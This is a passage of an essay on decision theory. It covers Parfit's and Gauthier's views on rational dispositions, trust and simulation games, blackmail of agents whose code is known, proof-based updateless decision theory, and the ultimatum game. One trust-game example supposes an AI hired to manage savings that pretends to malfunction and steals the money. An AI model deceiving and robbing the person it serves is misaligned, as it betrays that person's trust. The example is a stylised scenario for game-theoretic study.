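Parfit also asks when the disposition has to be beneficial. He imagines someone who becomes disposed to ignore all threats, to avoid enslavement by the only other person on an island. The other person then threatens to blow them both up unless they hand over a coconut. Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on any disposition that one had good reason to acquire, which here means refusing and dying. He later required that one still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. But if the disposition once saved this person's life, refusing is still rational under the revised rule.

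Gauthier could instead require that the disposition still be beneficial when the agent acts. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it removes the reason to pay the driver. Trustworthiness benefits the hitchhiker in the desert, but once in town the hitchhiker would be $1,000 better off without it. Anyone who defends paying on Gauthier's grounds must therefore count past benefits, and must explain in some other way why the islander should hand over the coconut.

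Gauthier also argues that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the hitchhiker gets the ride because he is disposed to pay, and that the later payment is only a regrettable side effect. A deterministic program cannot have this disposition without paying, since the code that makes it pay in the driver's test also makes it pay in town. This shows that the program will pay, but not that paying is rational. On Parfit's view, an act can be irrational even if the agent's dispositions make it impossible to act differently.

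Functional decision theory can recommend paying the driver without endorsing the mad behaviour in the robber story. The driver forecasts the payment itself, so the theory, unlike Parfit's Self-interest Theory, treats the forecast as depending on what the agent's decision procedure does in town. The robber responds to the drug, and would leave whether or not the manuscripts burned.

### A predictor who has to pay to look

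The driver in the story always checks the agent's promise. A real driver might skip the check if it cost something. Kovařík and colleagues make the predictor a player with its own interests, in a *trust game*. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering hiring an AI from the company Bobble to manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and steals all $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

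| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Let $d$ be the probability that Bobble has told its AI to defect. Alice's expected payoff from trusting is $25(1-d)-100d = 25-125d$, so she trusts only if $d$ is at most 20%. But if she trusts, Bobble does better by defecting, so in every Nash equilibrium she walks out and both get nothing.

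Bobble now shares enough of the source code for Alice to simulate the AI, which requires paying a programmer $7,000. If she finds that the AI will cooperate, she trusts it. Otherwise, she walks out. The AI either cannot tell whether she has simulated it or cannot change its behavior in response.

Alice cannot simply simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by trusting blindly. But if she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In equilibrium each side therefore has to randomise in a way that leaves the other indifferent. For Alice, trusting blindly and simulating are worth

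$$25-125d \qquad\text{and}\qquad 25(1-d)-7=18-25d.$$

These are equal when $d = 0.07$, so Bobble defects 7% of the time. If Alice trusts blindly with probability $t$ and simulates otherwise, Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and $150t$ by defecting. The two payoffs are equal when $t = 1/6$, so Alice simulates five times out of six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

That is $8,750 less than the $50,000 they would share if Bobble always cooperated and Alice always trusted it. Simulations cost about $5,833, and the other $2,917 is profit they lose when a simulation reveals a defector and Alice walks out. The AI robs her about 1.2% of the time.

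A worse equilibrium also remains. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice would lose more by simulating than she would gain, so she walks out without simulating. Bobble then gets nothing regardless of what its AI would have done, so it has no reason to change.

The same reasoning applies to a hitchhiking agent whose owner chooses its code before it meets a driver. Suppose the driver can spend $20 to learn for certain whether the agent will pay. Looking saves the driver $100 whenever the agent would refuse, so the driver is indifferent if 20% of agents would refuse. The agent gains $999,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses and the driver does not look, so it is indifferent if the driver looks once in a thousand times. Because the ride is worth so much more to the agent than the fare, this small chance of inspection is enough to make it pay 80% of the time. The driver still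 earns $700 on average.

All of this is consistent with causal decision theory, because Bobble writes its instructions before Alice looks. If the AI could reconsider once it had her money, it would be in the same position as the hitchhiker who has reached town.

### Simulation at different costs

Kovařík and colleagues call a game with this option a *simulation game* and write simulating as an extra action, $S$, for the first player. If the second player's action is $b$ and simulation costs $c$, the payoffs from simulating are

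$$u_1(S,b)=\max_a u_1(a,b)-c, \qquad u_2(S,b)=u_2(\mathrm{br}(b),b),$$

where $\mathrm{br}(b)$ is the first player's best response to $b$. A fixed rule decides between equally good responses.

If someone subsidises simulation, so that $c$ is negative, the first player always simulates, which turns the second player's choice into a commitment. Bobble's best commitment is to cooperate. If $c$ is very high, nobody simulates and the equilibria are those of the original game. This is certain once $c$ exceeds the difference between the simulator's best possible payoff and the most it can guarantee itself. For Alice that difference is $25,000, though she already stops simulating once the cost passes $20,000.

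Between these extremes, making simulation cheaper does not make Alice use it more. Bobble defects with probability $c/100$, where $c$ is the cost in thousands of dollars, so cutting the cost from \$7,000 to \$1,000 lowers his defection rate from 7% to 1%. Alice's average gain rises to \$23,750, but she still simulates five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation games generally follow this pattern. Except at a finite number of costs where the equilibria jump, a small change in cost can leave the simulator's equilibrium behaviour unchanged while the other player's probabilities change linearly.

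They also define a *generalised trust game*, in which both players would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium if the second player could commit to an action. The only obstacle to cooperation is then that the first player cannot trust the second. They prove that cheap enough simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The theorem assumes that whenever two responses are equally good for the first player, they also give the second player the same payoff. It does not guarantee that the players will reach the better equilibrium, and in Alice's case walking out remains an equilibrium even when simulation is free.

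Outside this class, simulation can harm the simulator alone or both players. In one example, two people can start a business that earns each 100. The second person then protects their share with a four-letter password. The first can try to guess it, and ends up with 200 in total if the guess is right, or goes to jail, with a payoff of −999, if it is wrong. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess would almost certainly fail, and the business goes ahead. But if the first person can cheaply simulate the second, they can learn the password and steal the money. This would leave the second person with −10, so they refuse to join the business. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

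Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. An agent's owner therefore cannot assume that publishing its code will help, and has to look at the particular game.

### Agents whose randomness the predictor cannot foresee

In these results, the simulator learns exactly what the other side will do, even if the other side randomises. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024), the simulator learns only the probability of each action.

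This removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game. In the 2024 version, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. She and Bob each gain $20,000 if it cooperates, and it takes her $100,000 if it defects. Simulating the robot costs $2,000. If the robot cooperates with probability $p$, Alice's expected gain from trusting it is $120p-100$ thousand dollars.

Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can lower the rate to 85%, where she just recovers the cost of simulating, and then go lower still, because she has already spent the $2,000 by the time she decides whether to trust. He stops at 83.3%, where she expects to gain nothing by trusting. But Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation. If she doesn't simulate, Bob's best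 robot always defects, so she walks out.

The sequel generalizes this result to any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting and must choose a response that no other response would improve on for both players. It proves that learning the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both players in such games.

The hitchhiker decides after the driver has acted, so it has the same problem if it can toss a coin in town and the driver cannot predict the result. It would like to pay with 10% probability, because 0.1 × $1,000 just covers the driver's $100. A driver who expects this gains nothing from the ride and will not spend even $20 on checking. Without a check, the hitchhiker has no reason to pay, so the driver leaves it in the desert. The hitchhiker would do better to give up its private source of randomness, for example by handing over the seed of its random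 number generator before the driver looks.

Alice can benefit from learning the odds that the robot will cooperate if she can trust it partially without its knowing. In the example, she secretly registers her business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. Cooperation then gains each side only $10,000, but the robot can steal only $25,000. If the robot cooperates with probability $p$, partial trust is worth $35p-25$ thousand dollars to her, so she prefers full trust only if $p$ is at least 88.2%. Bob gains more from full trust, so he has a reason not to set $p$ below that level. At that level full trust is worth about $5,900 to Alice, which leaves her some money to spend on simulation.

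In the equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time and occasionally submits one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates the robot and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating. When simulation costs $2,000, Bob submits the defecting robot 8% of the time and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. On average, she gains about $3,400 and he gains about $17,200. The equilibrium requires that the robot cannot distinguish full trust from partial trust, because otherwise it could adjust its odds of cooperating to each.

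Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds of the other player's actions can also help when players must first choose the same project and then trust each other to carry it out. If they prefer different projects, Alice has a reason to simulate Bob's robot, because she needs to find out which one it will choose.

Unpredictable randomness can also make a bargain possible. If the simulator learns only the odds, a randomly generated password stays secret. Kovařík and colleagues add the password problem to the partial-trust game and let Bob opt out at the start. Bob opts out if Alice can foresee the robot's exact choices, because she would steal his profits. If she can learn only their odds, there is an equilibrium in which both profit.

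## Blackmail by someone who holds the agent's source code

The hitchhiker does well if the driver predicts that it will pay, but an agent whose code a blackmailer has read does well if the blackmailer predicts that it will refuse, because threatening an agent makes sense only if it will give in. Soares and Fallenstein describe three cases in which an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market and an AI researcher with a reputation for honesty has its source code and can predict it perfectly. Amounts below are in millions of dollars unless they carry a dollar sign.

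### A threat made only to those who will pay

In Counterfactual Blackmail, a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least 150 each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and the only way to stop it is for the agent to wire the researcher 100. The researcher will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

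Suppose the researcher has released the virus. The agent loses 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses, and it cannot undo the release, so causal decision theory recommends paying. Evidential decision theory does too, because the agent already knows about the virus, just as the hitchhiker in town already knows about the rescue. The researcher foresees the payment, so he releases the virus and collects 100. He does not blackmail an agent that would refuse, so that agent loses nothing.

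Policy selection recommends refusal, since "pay if threatened" costs 100 and "refuse if threatened" costs 0. Soares and Fallenstein admit it seems strange for an agent to disregard what it has just observed. They suggest the agent is acting as if it couldn't tell a real virus from the researcher's forecast of how it would react to one.

An agent that would refuse blackmail never has to refuse a perfect predictor, because the predictor foresees the refusal and makes no threat. The agent's whole advantage therefore comes from how it would respond to a threat that is never made. This differs from the hitchhiker case, where an agent with the best policy does reach town and hand over the money.

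Schwarz thinks anyone who did end up in that situation would be insane to refuse. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing would not deter anybody. The blackmailer might have left a more stubborn person alone, but the victim can no longer choose to be left alone. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

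He also notices that functional decision theory gives refusing a high value based on scenarios in which no threat is made, which is odd because the agent doesn't refuse anything in those scenarios. So the agent must be asking what would happen if its decision procedure output "refuse" for this input, rather than what would happen if it performed the act of refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that correction without changing their advice.

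### Rewriting the program after someone has copied it

A causal agent that foresees Counterfactual Blackmail can protect itself by rewriting its code to refuse, as long as nobody has the code yet. The rewrite will cause anyone who later reads the code to predict a refusal.

Retro Blackmail removes this remedy. The researcher has the agent's *original* code, and the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher therefore has to predict what the original program would do with that chance.

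Suppose the available rewrite is a patch that makes the agent refuse all such demands. The agent's payoff depends on whether it applies the patch and on whether the stolen copy, as the researcher works through it, would do the same:

| | Copy would apply the patch | Copy would decline it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent applies the patch** | 0 | −150 |
| **Agent declines the patch** | 0 | −100 |

Causal decision theory treats the column as fixed, because nothing the agent does to itself now can alter a file on the researcher's computer. The patch makes no difference in the left column, where no threat comes, and raises the agent's loss from 100 to 150 in the right column, where the threat comes regardless. Declining the patch is never worse and sometimes better, so the agent declines it. The researcher foresees this too and makes the threat, and the agent loses 100.

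But one program makes both choices, and the researcher predicts it perfectly, so the −150 in the top row and the 0 in the bottom row cannot happen. The possible outcomes are 0 for an agent that applies the patch and −100 for one that doesn't.

A causal agent that is certain its copy would decline the patch expects the patch to cost it 50. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would spend 49 to prevent the installation. It would then pay the blackmailer as well and lose 149 in total, when it could have lost nothing. An evidential agent does better at this stage. It applies the patch because doing so would be conclusive evidence that the copy applies it too.

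### What a causal agent turns itself into

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent able to improve itself would fix only half of the flaw in its reasoning, so the problem still matters for such agents.

They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that the agent will play against a copy of itself. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a causal agent wants to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it sees no reason to change, only because it now regards the copy as a separate program that it can't influence.

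A causal agent that can rewrite itself freely therefore becomes a program that always does what would have looked best at the moment of rewriting. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box if the predictor examined it after that moment and two boxes if the predictor examined it before. A commenter on the essay *can you control the past* calls this successor by its usual nickname, "Son-of-CDT", and makes the usual complaint that it still ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite. Anyone who keeps an old backup of the agent can exploit those correlations.

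Adding policy selection to causal decision theory does not help with Retro Blackmail either. The agent would rank policies by their effects, and its policy still has no effect on the stolen copy. Functional decision theory does recommend applying the patch, because it treats the copy's output and the agent's as a single output. Causal reasoning leaves the program exposed only once it is running, so the owner can also solve the problem without a new theory by writing the original program to refuse. Every later copy will then contain the refusal.

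The causal agent has one way out if the researcher makes the forecast by running the stolen copy, because the agent then can't be sure that it isn't that copy. Suppose it thinks the chances are even and expects the other instance to decline the patch. If it is the copy, applying the patch prevents the threat and saves the original 100. If it is the original, the patch costs 50. Applying the patch is therefore better by 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, provided the copy cares about the original's money. The agent loses this way out if the researcher instead proves what the code will do without running it.

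### A message that arrives only if exactly one thing is true

So far causal reasoning has done badly. In Evidential Blackmail it gives the right answer and evidential reasoning gives the wrong one.

The agent has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it 150. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and predicts whether the agent would pay 100 on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay, or if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, but not otherwise. The message explains the whole procedure and asks for the 100. Paying can't prevent a scandal, and the researcher doesn't threaten to cause one.

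| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent would pay** | message arrives, agent loses 100 | no message, agent loses 150 |
| **Agent would refuse** | no message, agent loses 0 | message arrives, agent loses 150 |

The expected losses are

$$\text{payer: } 0.996\times 100+0.004\times 150=100.2, \qquad \text{refuser: } 0.996\times 0+0.004\times 150=0.6.$$

Both kinds of agent suffer the scandal equally often. The payer also hands over 100 whenever there is no scandal.

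Yet an evidential agent that has received the message pays. Given the message, paying implies that there is no scandal and a loss of 100, while refusing implies that there is one and a loss of 150. A causal agent refuses, because it holds the probability of scandal fixed, and paying then makes it 100 poorer whether or not there is a scandal. Functional decision theory also recommends refusing, because the output of a decision procedure affects whether the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal.

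The tickle defence, which evidential decision theorists use for the smoking lesion problem, is little help here. The message ties the scandal to the payment itself, so if the agent is still undecided about paying, its choice would still give it evidence about the scandal.

Levinstein and Soares tell the same story in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, with a homeowner who would lose $1,000,000 to a termite infestation and a letter whose sender asks for $1,000. They call it XOR Blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two", and consider it a decisive objection to evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky objects to the name in a LessWrong entry, *termite dilemma*, because the letter isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. A homeowner who would refuse to pay gets the letter only if the house has termites, so the sender has given them a valuable warning for free.

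### The evidential theorist's reply

Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends thinking about what a decision reveals instead of what it causes. From that standpoint, comparing 100.2 with 0.6 is wrong because those averages include agents who never got the message, and the agent who has to choose did get it. Among agents who got it, every payer loses 100 and every refuser loses 150.

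Evidential theorists have used this argument before, against a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor announces whether its bet will win. Given either announcement, the result of betting on the Red Sox is $1 better than that of betting on the Yankees, so evidential decision theory always recommends the Red Sox. Betting on the Red Sox loses an average of 70 cents per game. Causal decision theory recommends the Yankees, which gains an average of 70 cents.

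Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that this average covers the wrong population of acts. Those who back the Red Sox do better both among bettors who have heard that they will win and among bettors who have heard that they will lose. Ahmed and Price also think the story is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on whether anyone can coherently believe in backward causation.

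Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, accepts that evidential agents come out ahead if one groups agents by what they know when they choose, but he thinks this grouping amounts to assuming evidential decision theory. He prefers, as in Newcomb's problem, to group them by the facts they cannot control. In Evidential Blackmail, he therefore compares payers with refusers separately for each state of the company. If there is no scandal, payers are 100 worse off, and if there is one, both lose 150. Functional decision theorists ignore both groupings and average over everyone. Schwarz concludes that arguments from who gets rich always beg the question, including those from his own side. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, similarly complains that for almost any two theories, someone can devise a case in which one does better on average than the other.

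That seems right, and it means the 100.2 does not refute the evidential theorist. It is still awkward for them, because the evidential agent pays once a message arrives, even though beforehand it prefers a policy of refusing and would give up almost 99.6 to bind itself to one. Causal agents show the same reversal in Counterfactual Blackmail, so causal theorists are in a poor position to object to it.

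The older charge against evidential decision theory is that it rewards agents for "managing the news" or, in David Lewis's phrase, "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, argue that Newcomb's problem does not establish this, because functional decision theory also recommends taking only one box and does not manage the news. They think XOR Blackmail supports the charge, but they prefer a case without an exotic predictor.

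In one case, John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90% after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He now sees red. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure of torture. If he does, the light may be red only because he paid in the first round, and in one version of the case his probability of torture falls to about 86.7%. An evidential agent therefore pays. But payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only makes red lights more frequent, so each one is weaker evidence of torture.

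Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree and don't want to argue over the word, but they think John wastes his dollar whatever the theory is called.

An evidential agent responds better when the researcher predicts by simulation, because Treutlein's point that the agent may be the simulation then applies. Suppose the researcher always runs the agent on the message before deciding whether to send it. Reading the message then no longer shows that the researcher sent it. Under the halfing rule for self-locating beliefs, the agent's expected losses from paying and refusing are the same 100.2 and 0.6 calculated in advance. Under thirding they are about 100.1 and 1.2, so the agent refuses under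 either rule.

### Finding the best policy by searching for proofs

Functional decision theory needs a graph of what depends on the program's output, and nobody knows a general method for drawing one. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory that doesn't need the graph. It works directly on two programs. The agent's program, $A()$, returns a policy. The program $E()$ describes the whole environment, including the agent, the researcher and the stolen copy, and returns an outcome.

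The procedure also receives a list of possible outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of policies. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof of

$$A()=\pi \;\rightarrow\; E()=o,$$

which means "if the agent's program returns policy $\pi$, the outcome is $o$". The proof has to be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The procedure returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. If it finds none at all, it returns whichever policy comes first alphabetically.

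To simplify Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein don't let the agent rewrite itself. The policies are Pay and Refuse, and the outcomes are 0, −100 and −150.

1. The procedure starts with outcome 0 and Pay. If the agent's program returns Pay, the stolen copy does too, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses 100. There is no proof that paying leads to 0.
2. It moves on to outcome 0 and Refuse. If the agent's program returns Refuse, so does the copy, and the researcher leaves the agent alone. This reasoning can be written out as a proof that refusing leads to 0, so the procedure returns Refuse and stops.

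The procedure works without anyone specifying where in the environment the agent's program is running. If the researcher has translated the code into another language, a proof that the two versions compute the same thing is enough. This partly answers MacAskill's question about what counts as the same program, although someone still has to write the world as a program first.

The procedure cannot run on a real computer. Getting past step 1 requires establishing that no proof exists, which a search through infinitely many candidates can never do. The procedure would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they intend the procedure as a definition of the best policy, not as software. A practical version could search only for proofs up to some maximum length.

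A more damaging limitation is that the procedure needs certainty. In Evidential Blackmail, refusing leads to 0 or to −150 depending on the scandal, so neither outcome can be proved, and the same problem arises for paying. The procedure then defaults to the alphabetically first policy, Pay, which has an expected loss of 100.2. It would also fail in Retro Blackmail if the researcher were right only 99% of the time. And if the researcher and the agent each search for proofs about the other, Peano arithmetic may be too weak to prove what either will do.

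The procedure can also fail because anything follows from an impossible premise. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that this program never returns Med, and it follows that if it returned Med, the outcome would be 3, or anything else. The procedure may therefore name Med as the best policy for this program. Similarly, if one asks what is best for a program that always refuses blackmail, the procedure finds a vacuous proof at step 1 that paying leads to 0, and it recommends paying.

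Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that an agent using the procedure to make its own choices is safe from this. Suppose Peano arithmetic did prove that the agent never pays. The procedure would find the worthless proof at step 1 and return Pay, so the agent would pay, which is a contradiction. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it contains no proof that the agent never pays, and step 1 correctly finds nothing.

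This solves the agent's problem, but it doesn't justify treating "what would happen if the program did otherwise" as "what follows logically from its doing otherwise" in general. Replacing proofs with probabilities to handle chance brings back the difficulty that evidential agents have with acts they are certain not to choose. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure it always makes sense to ask what would follow if a program did something it doesn't do. They wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and what it would mean to ask what happens if the rock chooses High.

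### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would refuse to pay is never threatened, so refusing loses nothing. If the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail instead predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability $R$, and threatens whoever seems likely to pay, an agent that pays when threatened loses $100R$ on average and one that refuses loses $150(1-R)$. Refusing is better when $R$ is above 0.6. At 99% accuracy, the average loss is 1.5 for refusing and 99 for paying.

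*Functional Decision Theory* discusses a similar case under the name "mechanical blackmail", and its example agent, Fiona, refuses even when the blackmailer is an imperfect predictor. Fiona doesn't want to switch to causal reasoning for a moment while holding the letter, either. A blackmailer who can predict the refusal can also predict the switch. But an imperfect predictor still has to be good enough, and how good depends on the stakes. For a demand $D$ and a threatened loss $L$, refusing is the better policy only if

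$$R>\frac{L}{L+D}.$$

The blackmailer's error rate matters in Schwarz's example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million predictions. With one error in 10,000, a policy of refusing costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs about $1, so functional decision theory also recommends paying. It gives the insane-looking advice to refuse only when the blackmailer is so reliable that hardly any refuser would receive a demand. Schwarz can still say that those few should pay, but they are much rarer than "extremely reliable" suggests.

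### When the blackmailer threatens everyone

If the researcher releases the virus whatever the forecast, the agent's code has no influence on the threat. Refusing then costs 150 and paying costs 100, so causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend paying. If an agent can't tell which kind of blackmailer it faces, the better policy depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a fraction $g$ of blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest predict perfectly. A policy of paying costs 100 and a policy of refusing costs $150g$ on average, so refusing is better when $g < 2/3$.

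Indiscriminate threats are expensive, however, because the virus also costs the researcher 150 when the agent refuses. A researcher who cannot read the code but thinks the agent will pay with probability $r$ expects to gain $100r-150(1-r)=250r-150$. This is positive only when $r$ is above 0.6, so a researcher who can't predict which agents will pay has no reason to threaten them if more than 40% refuse.

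Schwarz proposes a simpler way to produce agents that refuse, by changing what they want. If a causal agent's dislike of giving in is worth more than 50 to it, it will let the virus go off. If the owner puts this pride into the original program, it also works against Retro Blackmail, and nobody has to make sense of impossible premises. But a proud agent also refuses blackmailers who threaten everyone, and loses 150 where it could have lost 100. The proposal also leaves open what an agent should do if it wants only money.

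Schwarz also points out that someone might deliberately punish agents that use functional decision theory by offering them worse options than everyone else. An engineer who expected this would be wise not to build such an agent. A comment on the forum post *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that attackers could single out the followers of any theory, so losing to such an attacker is no evidence that the theory is bad. This argument is fair for attackers who care about the theory itself, but less convincing for the researcher in these cases, who cares only whether the agent will pay.

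The hardest opponent is a researcher who would normally threaten only likely payers but has made a binding commitment to ignore predicted refusals. An agent that takes the commitment as given will pay 100, since refusing can no longer prevent the threat. But if the researcher can see from the agent's code that it pays in such cases, the researcher has a reason to make the commitment. An agent programmed to refuse even then removes that reason, provided the researcher reads the code before committing, because the commitment would only lose the researcher 150. If the researcher has already committed, refusing costs the agent 50 more than paying, so each side has a reason to commit first.

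An agent that can read the researcher's code could try to distinguish someone who would have threatened everybody anyway from someone who adopted a rule of threatening everybody because it makes agents pay. It would pay only the first kind. A researcher who expects this has an incentive to write code that makes the rule look as if it had always been there.

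## The ultimatum game when the proposer reads the responder's program

The economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the ultimatum game in 1982. The proposer offers the responder a split of $10, here in whole dollars. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing, and there is no second round. An agent that refuses an offer therefore gives up a gain, whereas one that refuses blackmail protects money it already has.

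*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) compares the game to the sale of a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who stubbornly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

The textbook solution works backwards from the last move, as Schank and Miller (2026) explain in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. A responder who wants only money prefers $1 to nothing, so it accepts any positive offer. The proposer knows this and offers $1. There are other Nash equilibria. For example, if the responder would reject anything below $5 and the proposer offers $5, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Backward reasoning excludes this equilibrium because the responder would not want to reject a lower offer once it was made.

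People do not play this way. Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* reports that proposers in the 1982 experiment offered 37% of the money on average, and that the most common offer was an equal split. Schank and Miller summarize several meta-analyses, in which the mean offer was 41.5%, the mean acceptance threshold was 27.1%, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Inexperience doesn't explain the rejections, because Cooper and Dutcher found in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* that responders reject low offers more often as they gain experience.

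Nobody in these experiments had read anyone's code, and a concern for fairness can explain much of the behaviour without any prediction. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5% in a version where a rejection could not hurt the proposer. An agent that cares about fairness may have a reason to reject $1 whether or not anyone predicts the rejection, so the rest of this section assumes an agent that wants only money.

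### A threshold that the proposer can read

Suppose the proposer has $10 to divide in whole dollars, and the responder is a program that accepts any offer of at least $t$. The proposer reads the code before making an offer. The proposer gets $10-t$ by offering exactly $t$, less by offering more, and nothing by offering less, so it offers $t$. A program that accepts any positive offer gets $1, one that rejects anything under $5 gets $5, and one that rejects anything under $9 gets $9. A threshold of $10 would be a mistake, because the proposer would get nothing whether the program accepted or rejected, and would have no reason to offer $10.

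Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, call this a reversal of the game, because the proposer can now only react to the responder. In their model, successful strategies spread through a population. If proposers know nothing about responders, low offers that everyone accepts take over. If proposers have even a small chance of finding out who accepts low offers, a population that offers and demands a high share can also sustain itself, and random fluctuations favour it in the long run. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, vary the probability that the proposer knows the responder's threshold, and find that average thresholds rise even when proposers only sometimes know them. Both models concern which strategies prosper, so they are more useful to a program's owner than to a program that has already received an offer.

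Being able to read the code costs the proposer $8, since it keeps $1 instead of the $9 it would keep in the textbook solution. But reading still helps it against any particular program, as a comment under the forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. A proposer who can't read the code might offer $5 to a program with a $9 threshold and get nothing. Being able to read the code hurts the proposer only because it gives owners a reason to write such programs. Declining to read would help only if owners knew about it when they set their thresholds.

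Human proposers resist this reversal. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006), proposers could find out the responder's minimum acceptable offer for free. In theory, the responder should then get most of the money. More proposers looked as the experiment went on, but most of those who looked refused to offer more than half, so the free information hurt proposers only a little. An owner who expects a human proposer should therefore be wary of setting a threshold of $9.

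### When the offer is $1

Suppose a program with a $9 threshold sees an offer of $1. The proposer has already read the program's code and made its forecast. The program gets a dollar if it accepts and nothing if it rejects.

Yudkowsky notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend accepting the offer, for the same reasons they recommend that the hitchhiker not pay once in town.

*Sequential choice* also recommends accepting. On this view, a rational agent does whatever is best from the present point onwards and treats its earlier plans only as forecasts of its own behaviour. On the rival view, *resolute choice*, an agent with good reason to adopt a plan should carry it out when the time comes, even if a fresh calculation would favour something else. The plan "reject anything under $9" was worth $9 in advance, and "accept anything" was worth $1, so a resolute agent rejects.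 Policy selection also recommends rejecting, even if the agent never made a plan, as when a program first considers the question after the proposer has read its code.

A defender of sequential choice can say that the plan was meant to get a good offer and has failed. Rejecting the dollar now won't bring the good offer back. The resolute agent's best answer is that, as with the hitchhiker, the code that the other side examined also makes the final choice. A program that accepts $1 at this point has a threshold of $1, and the proposer would have found that threshold when it read the code.

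Someone who follows Parfit will still call the rejection irrational, even if the owner was right to write the stubborn program. Yudkowsky finds this unsatisfying, because an agent throwing a "usefully irrational" tantrum might as easily demand $9 as $5. But if the proposer will meet any threshold, the choice isn't arbitrary, because under causal decision theory the owner should write a program that demands $9. Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger when the proposer can be stubborn too.

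A proposer who reads code perfectly, wants only money and can offer any amount would never offer this program $1, so if the program receives that offer, at least one of these assumptions is false. The proposer may have misread the code, been unable to offer more, or adopted a policy of not giving in to high thresholds.

The proposer might instead find the threshold by running the program on every possible offer. A program with a $9 threshold would then see a $1 offer only in simulation. If it knows this and cares about the real responder's money, it should reject the offer even under causal decision theory, because accepting would cause the proposer to offer the real responder less. The same reasoning supports a $5 threshold, since a program with that threshold would see a $4 offer only in simulation. The reasoning therefore explains why a causal agent might keep a threshold it already has,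 but not which threshold it should have.

### Proposers who misread the code or cannot change the offer

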